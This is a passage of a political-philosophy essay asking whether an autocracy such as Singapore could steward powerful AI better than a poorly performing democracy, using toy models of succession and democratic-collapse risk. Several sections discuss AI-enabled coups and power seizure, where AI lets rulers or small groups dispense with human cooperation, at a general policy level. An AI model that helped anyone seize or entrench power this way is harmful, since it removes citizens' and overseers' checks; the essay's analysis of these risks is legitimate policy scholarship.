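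A person who judges governments only by their results can therefore accept the comparison argument. On this view, Singapore is the better steward if it would protect rights better than D, because D's elections have no value in themselves. In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, Bagg takes seriously a similar challenge, Daniel Bell's case for choosing leaders by merit. He grants that if such a system performed well, the usual defences of democracy as valuable in itself would start to seem unconvincing.

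But someone can accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion, because the other premises may be false. Arneson himself writes, "I am for democracy, on instrumental grounds", and he does not claim that an attractive autocracy is feasible now or likely soon. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), he holds that democracy is legitimate when its operation over time has better consequences than any feasible alternative. A regime does not meet that standard just by having a good record so far or by outperforming one bad democracy.

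Arneson also sees why his one-party state might not last. It would need officers who would not stage a coup, so it might have to test their political loyalty before promoting them. If its hold on power were shaky, it might have to take away the liberties it was set up to protect. He argues that a state that can survive only by unjust repression should let another government replace it. Singapore's leaders have never fully faced that choice, but in 1987 they detained 22 people even though their hold on power was hardly in danger.

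Other philosophers reject the first premise because they think democracy has value apart from its results. Kapelner argues that citizens who govern together serve one another by establishing justice, and that this relationship is valuable in itself. Good policies from the PAP could not replace it. This is a good reason for Indians to keep their elections, but a weaker reason for a Kenyan to want India to control powerful AI, because Kenyans have no part in governing India.

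### Counting political rights

A defender of D can object to the second premise because voting is itself a right. Rawls lists it among the basic liberties, along with free speech and freedom from arbitrary arrest. A record that leaves out the right to vote makes S look better than it is.

How much difference this makes depends on the weight of political rights. Suppose S leads D by L points on the other rights and trails by P points on political rights. Political rights reverse the order if their share of the total weight is greater than:

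L ÷ (L + P)

With Freedom House's latest scores converted to percentages, Singapore leads India by 9.4 points on the rule of law and personal autonomy but trails it by 30 on political rights. India therefore comes out ahead overall if political rights get as little as about 24% of the total weight. India also leads on expression and association, so counting those rights would strengthen its position.

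Political rights need more weight for the United States to rank above Singapore if the only other rights compared are physical integrity rights. Suppose Singapore scores 1.5 on the Political Terror Scale and the United States scores 3, with level 1 worth 100 points and level 5 worth none. Singapore then leads by 37.5 points on physical integrity and trails by 32.5 on political rights, so political rights would need more than about 0.54 of the total weight to put the United States ahead. The conversion is arbitrary, since nothing shows that one level of terror is equivalent to a 25-point loss of political freedom. But the example shows that someone who cares most about torture and killing may reasonably rank Singapore higher, provided that they also accept how the scale treats Singapore's executions and canings.

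Some people would go further and say that no amount of political freedom can make up for torture. They would compare physical integrity rights first and consider political freedom only to break a tie. On this view, the objection fails whenever S clearly protects physical integrity rights better than the democracy does.

Arneson's deeper reply is that nobody has a basic moral right to an equal say. He imagines five strangers stranded on a mountain so steep that they must rope themselves together. Three are experienced mountaineers and two are beginners. The beginners ask for an equal vote on the route, because a mistake would affect all five equally. Arneson sides with the mountaineers, arguing that a person has no right to take part in a decision if doing so makes it worse and seriously harms others. To meet the objection that an emergency is a special case, he supposes that the mountain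 is so tall that the five will spend their whole lives climbing down.

The example is persuasive largely because of features that governments lack. All five climbers want to get down alive, and everybody knows which three have the experience. The mountaineers are on the same rope, so a bad decision could kill them too. Citizens, however, disagree about goals, and a minister who detains a critic is not imprisoned himself. Even Arneson does not conclude that experts have a right to rule. He notes that they might make better laws but leave people less public-spirited and less willing to cooperate, so that giving everyone a vote would work better overall.

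Including political rights in the record also changes the case for democratic AI stewards, because part of the reason for preferring democracies would then be that they are democracies. This is not circular, since being able to vote matters a great deal to those who can. But people in third countries get no vote from a democratic steward or an autocratic one, so they have less reason to care about this part of the record.

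### Bad rulers who are never replaced

The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because powerful AI could make a change of ruler much more dangerous. Amodei worries that an autocrat with such systems would no longer need officials and soldiers who might refuse his orders. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report on how a small group could seize power, likewise starts from the fact that even dictators now rely on other people. If rulers no longer needed that help, a good record under earlier rulers would offer little protection against the next one.

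The earlier succession example can include this danger. As before, the autocracy scores 80 under a good ruler and 30 under a bad one, the democracy scores 65, and a good ruler has a good successor with probability 0.7. But now nobody ever replaces a bad ruler with a good one. The autocracy is still well governed after n successions only if every succession went well, so with persistence p its expected score is:

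30 + 50 × pⁿ

With p at 0.7, the expected score is 65 after one succession, 54.5 after two, 47 after three and about 38 after five. In the original example, the score never fell below 55. The average over the first four rulers falls from just above 65 to about 62, so the autocracy's good early years no longer make up for the later ones. At a persistence of 0.9, the autocracy stays ahead of the democracy through three successions instead of four.

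The best answer to this objection is that a democracy can fall permanently too. *AI-enabled coups* lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and warns that one could happen even in an established democracy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the same point about an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the project succeeded, liberal democracy would depend on "the goodwill and competence of the few actors" in control, even though the usual argument for the project is that the United States is a liberal democracy and China is not. Americans would then be like Pettit's Nora, who lives well only as long as somebody else wishes it.

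Suppose, then, that the democracy has a yearly risk q of collapsing into permanent bad rule, with a score of 30. After t years its expected score is:

30 + 35 × (1 − q)ᵗ

If each autocrat rules for 20 years, the two states have equal expected scores when (1 − q)ᵗ = (10/7) × pⁿ, where t is 20n. Solving for q gives the break-even risk. The democracy has the higher expected score if its true risk is below this.

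| Persistence in the autocracy | After 40 years | After 60 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.89% a year | 1.18% | 1.42% |
| 0.8 | 0.22% | 0.52% | 0.76% |
| 0.9 | none | none | 0.17% |

"None" means the autocracy is still ahead of a democracy that never collapses. The break-even risk rises over time because the autocracy's early lead matters less. In the very long run, the democracy does better if its chance of surviving 20 years is greater than the chance that a good autocrat has a good successor. For a persistence of 0.7, that means a yearly risk of collapse below about 1.8 per cent.

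Historical data offer some guide to a democracy's risk of failing. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) used survival models, which estimate how likely a democracy is to fail in a given year if it has lasted until then. Rich countries with growing economies and long experience of democracy had by far the lowest risk. To test the method, Treisman fitted the models to data up to 2017 and used them to rank countries by their risk of failing in 2019 or 2020. V-Dem later recorded seven failures among electoral democracies, four of which were among the 20 he had ranked most at risk. All four of the liberal democracies that lost that status were on his separate list for liberal democracies.

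The estimated yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States reached almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century and was below 1 in 3,000 by 2016, according to the political science site Good Authority. It was 78 times higher in Germany in 1932, just before Hitler took power, and 203 times higher in Chile in 1972, a year before Pinochet's coup. One in 3,000 is about 0.03 per cent, well below every figure in the table. On this estimate, American democracy would have the higher expected score after 40 years unless the autocracy's persistence was above about 0.83. The published version of the study, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), still describes the probability of an American breakdown as extremely low.

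There are good reasons to think this estimate is too low. The blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, on Skeptonomics, points out that events such as the 2008 recession affect many countries at once, so a thousand years of democratic history, added up across countries, contain far fewer than a thousand independent tests. Its rough guess for the yearly risk is 0.2 to 1 per cent. This matters because most of the break-even figures for persistences of 0.8 and 0.9 fall in or close to that range.

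The estimate of 1 in 3,000 comes from the Polity dataset, whose coders lowered the American score to 5 at the end of 2020, one point below their line for a democracy, and raised it to 8 in 2021. The model had made such a drop look almost impossible. Few people would say that American democracy ended and began again within months, but the episode shows that a model which relies heavily on a country's wealth and age can fail to reflect what the country's leaders are doing. Treisman himself thinks it quite plausible that the quality of American democracy will decline even if it survives, according to *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. In the example, the score would then slip from 65 without democracy collapsing.

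Past democratic breakdowns were also seldom permanent. Argentina, Uruguay and Chile all returned to democracy after their generals failed or lost support. The relevant risk for the example is irreversible collapse, which used to be much less likely than a breakdown. But if AI lets bad autocrats stay in power for ever, it would do the same for someone who had overthrown a democracy.

AI could make breakdowns more frequent as well as longer. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues that as such tools spread, fewer people will be needed to disrupt a government. Elected incumbents may be an even greater danger. In the Freedom House data since 1972, incumbents caused about three-quarters of the falls from "free" status, and coups caused most of the rest. Incumbents would also be the first to control a government's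 AI systems.

The choice of D matters more here than the general dispute about risk. A rich democracy with a long history probably does better than the autocracy on the break-even figures, unless AI greatly raises its risk. But D in the comparison argument has a poor record, and such states are often poorer and less stable. India was one of the seven electoral democracies that V-Dem recorded as failing in 2019–20. A state with a yearly risk of 2 per cent would do worse than the autocracy at every point in the table.

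A defender of S can also argue that AI might make good rule permanent. Suppose each good ruler has some chance of binding all later rulers to govern well. At a persistence of 0.7, this chance would have to be at least 41 per cent for the autocracy's long-run score to match that of a democracy that never collapses. It is hard to see how a ruler could do this while keeping his own freedom of action, because his successor could probably undo anything he could. If he did give up that freedom, his people's rights would be secure in the sense that matters here, even without elections. In 1989, Singapore's leaders instead removed a limit that the courts had just placed on them.

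### A rule in favour of democracies

One could also accept that S might be better than D in some cases, but deny that people can reliably recognise those cases. On this view, people should follow a rule of preferring democracies, just as a hospital may forbid surgeons to operate on their own relatives even though some would do it well. This response to the comparison argument is a reconstruction, though it draws on familiar arguments about rules.

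An example with invented numbers shows how a rule of always favouring the democracy can be more reliable than judging each case. Suppose the democracy is the better steward in 80 per cent of pairs, and investigators have a 70 per cent chance of judging any given pair correctly. In 100 pairs, the autocracy is better in 20, and the investigators recognise 14 of these. They also wrongly favour the autocracy in 24 of the other 80. When they conclude that the autocracy is better, they are right in only 14 of 38 cases, or 37 per cent. They should follow the rule unless they judge more than 80 per cent of pairs correctly.

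Self-interest makes errors more likely. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that leaders who feared a seizure of power might respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. They could sincerely believe they were making everyone safer. An AI company that wants a Gulf state's money, or a government that wants to place data centres there, has a similar reason to find that state's rights record acceptable. A rule that excludes autocracies leaves them less room to persuade themselves. Outsiders can also check fairly easily whether governments lose elections and leave office. Much of a state's treatment of its critics is harder to check, because people may be too afraid to talk about it.

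The best answer is that a rule could refer directly to the protection of rights. It might accept only states that have held no political prisoners for 20 years, whatever their form of government. Amodei has proposed similar rules for conduct. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would "make us more like our autocratic adversaries", and he thinks some large-scale uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda should count as crimes against humanity whoever commits them. If we can write rules about the conduct that matters, using elections as a substitute seems crude.

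The studies of repression strengthen this answer. Davenport and Armstrong found that, below a high threshold of democracy, becoming more democratic did not reduce abuse. If D is below that threshold, the 80 per cent in the example might be closer to 50, and an investigator who was right 70 per cent of the time would then do better than the rule. A rule favouring states with full competition between parties would fit the evidence much better than one favouring everything called a democracy, but it might exclude D along with S.

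Theorists of democracy face the same difficulty. Jack Knight and James Johnson argue that democracy should have priority over other ways of choosing institutions because it lets people test competing ideas and learn from the results. Crooked Timber's *Democratic legitimacy and democracy's priority* (2013) asks how anyone could tell whether this process works. If holding elections is enough by definition, the claim about results is empty. Otherwise, a democracy can hold elections without the process working, and the argument then gives no reason to favour that democracy.

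A rule about performance also has a weakness, because people must first agree on what counts as good performance. Kausikan and Freedom House would write very different rules. Bennett (2017), in *Democracy and its relationship with the market*, suggests avoiding this problem by judging a political system on its tendency to make good decisions, without assuming any one view of justice. In practice, this means favouring systems whose decision-makers are well informed and morally motivated, and he thinks democracy does best on that test. A critic using this approach could object to Singapore's newspaper licences without first proving that free speech matters more than order, because ministers who license the press are less likely to hear about their mistakes.

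A democracy fails Bennett's test in the same way if its government takes over the main broadcasters or dismisses officials who bring it bad news. The most defensible rule would probably require both a government that voters can remove and a minimum standard of treatment. Singapore would not meet the first requirement, and many of the democracies people might compare it with would struggle to meet the second.

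### People outside both states

The fourth premise assumes that a state that treats its own people well will also treat foreigners well. Most of the people an AI steward affects could be foreigners. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and Singapore's residents are less than 0.1 per cent. Even a perfect record at home is therefore evidence of how the state would treat very few of the people affected.

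Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related point about the race between the United States and China. A state may want to win for its own security. But to argue that it morally ought to win, someone who gives equal weight to people everywhere must show that its victory would be much better for the world. It might be better if the winner is a liberal democracy, because liberal democracies may be substantially less likely to misuse the power to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this reason without endorsing the race, which they think would harm even the winner.

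A democracy's good record at home may not extend abroad. The protection Sen attributes to democracy did not save Bengal from famine in 1943, because Bengalis, unlike British voters, could not remove the government responsible. People in other countries would be in much the same position under a democratic AI steward.

A democracy can also easily take away what it gives to foreigners. The US government estimates that its programme against AIDS abroad, which President Bush started in 2003, has saved about 25 million lives. In 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid and closed the agency that delivered much of it. Patients in Africa had no vote on that decision. By the definition of a secure right, their access to treatment had never been secure, because it depended on who governed in Washington.

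Foreigners still get some indirect protection from institutions that exist for citizens. The United States has held about 780 men at Guantánamo Bay since 2002, most of them without charge. American journalists investigated their cases, American lawyers represented them, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that they could challenge their detention before a judge. The protection was slow and incomplete, but it was more than Singapore's courts can give even a citizen detained on security grounds.

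Singapore's conduct abroad looks better in that it has not invaded or bombed other countries. But in 2023 Tom Andrews, the United Nations' special rapporteur on Myanmar, reported that companies based in Singapore had supplied Myanmar's military with $254 million worth of arms and related goods since the 2021 coup. He found no sign that Singapore's government had approved the trade, and after the government investigated, the trade fell by about 90 per cent within a year. India's state-owned companies also supplied the military.

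A small state also has little opportunity to abuse foreigners in their own countries. Singapore's peaceful record may reflect restraint, or only the fact that it is much weaker than the United States. Powerful AI would remove that limit, so the record is poor evidence of how Singapore would act afterwards.

How a state treats foreigners living under its power is better evidence. Singapore confined migrant workers during the pandemic, and people have died in American immigration detention. Both governments have treated outsiders worse than citizens when it suited them. This evidence does not clearly favour either state, which is a problem for anyone who relies on Singapore's better treatment of its own citizens.

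Some writers would deal with the problem by giving foreigners a say. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the idea that everyone affected by the moral limits built into an AI system should have a say in setting them. The argument is that nobody can prove which moral principles are correct, so whoever imposes them on others needs another justification, which a shared decision could provide. If this is right, neither Singapore nor the United States could justify its control of AI by appealing to its own constitution.

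A defender of the fourth premise can reply that domestic conduct is still the best evidence available. A government that tortures its own citizens is unlikely to treat outsiders well. This is a good reason to reject the worst governments, but it is little help in ranking two states that both treat most citizens tolerably.

### When neither state qualifies

Even if S is better than D, it does not follow that S should be a steward. If two people apply to drive a school bus and both have convictions for drunk driving, the one with fewer convictions is the better applicant, but the school should not hire either. Similarly, the mistreatment of minorities might disqualify D, while detention without trial and the execution of drug couriers might disqualify S.

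Arneson's remark about Canada shows that this response fails when all the alternatives are worse, since a bad government may then still be the right choice. A school can cancel the bus, but people may not be able to leave powerful AI without anyone in control of it.

Some democracies, such as Taiwan, have a better record than Singapore on both civil liberties and fair elections. Taiwan has no leading AI developer, but its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could use this position to demand a share in decisions about AI, although American pressure limits how far they could go.

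A group of states might also be a better steward of advanced AI than any one of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a project to build advanced AI may affect society so profoundly that it requires democratic consent. It warns that if one state runs a national project, others may fear for their security and sovereignty, and respond by racing or threatening conflict. It proposes a partnership between companies and a group of allied states led by the United States. This would give more people a vote in some member state, and members with better records could object to what the others did. China would probably still see the partnership as a threat.

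Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation to a race, possibly supplemented by carefully designed deterrence. They argue that the United States and China would both do better if neither raced, and that each can influence the other's actions. On their view, people who ask which state should win have already accepted a bad set of options. A defender of the sixth premise can answer that cooperation may fail, and that governments need to know which outcome to prefer if it does.

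The sixth premise, about availability, is hardest to satisfy for Singapore, because it has no leading AI developer. Comparing Singapore with a badly governed democracy therefore satisfies the premise about records but not this one. China does have a leading AI developer, but comparing it with the United States fails the premise about records, because China's rights record is much worse, including on physical integrity.

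The argument matters more in practice for smaller roles. A company that wants to build a data centre in Asia, or governments that need somewhere to test AI systems together, may have to choose between Singapore and a democracy such as India or the Philippines. The host would have much less power over foreigners than a state that controlled the leading models, and the arrangement could end after a few years, so one bad succession would do less damage. Singapore's honest administration and reliable commercial courts are relevant advantages here, and someone who chooses by how well rights are protected might reasonably prefer it. They would still have to ask what would happen to an employee there who publicly accused the government of misusing the systems.
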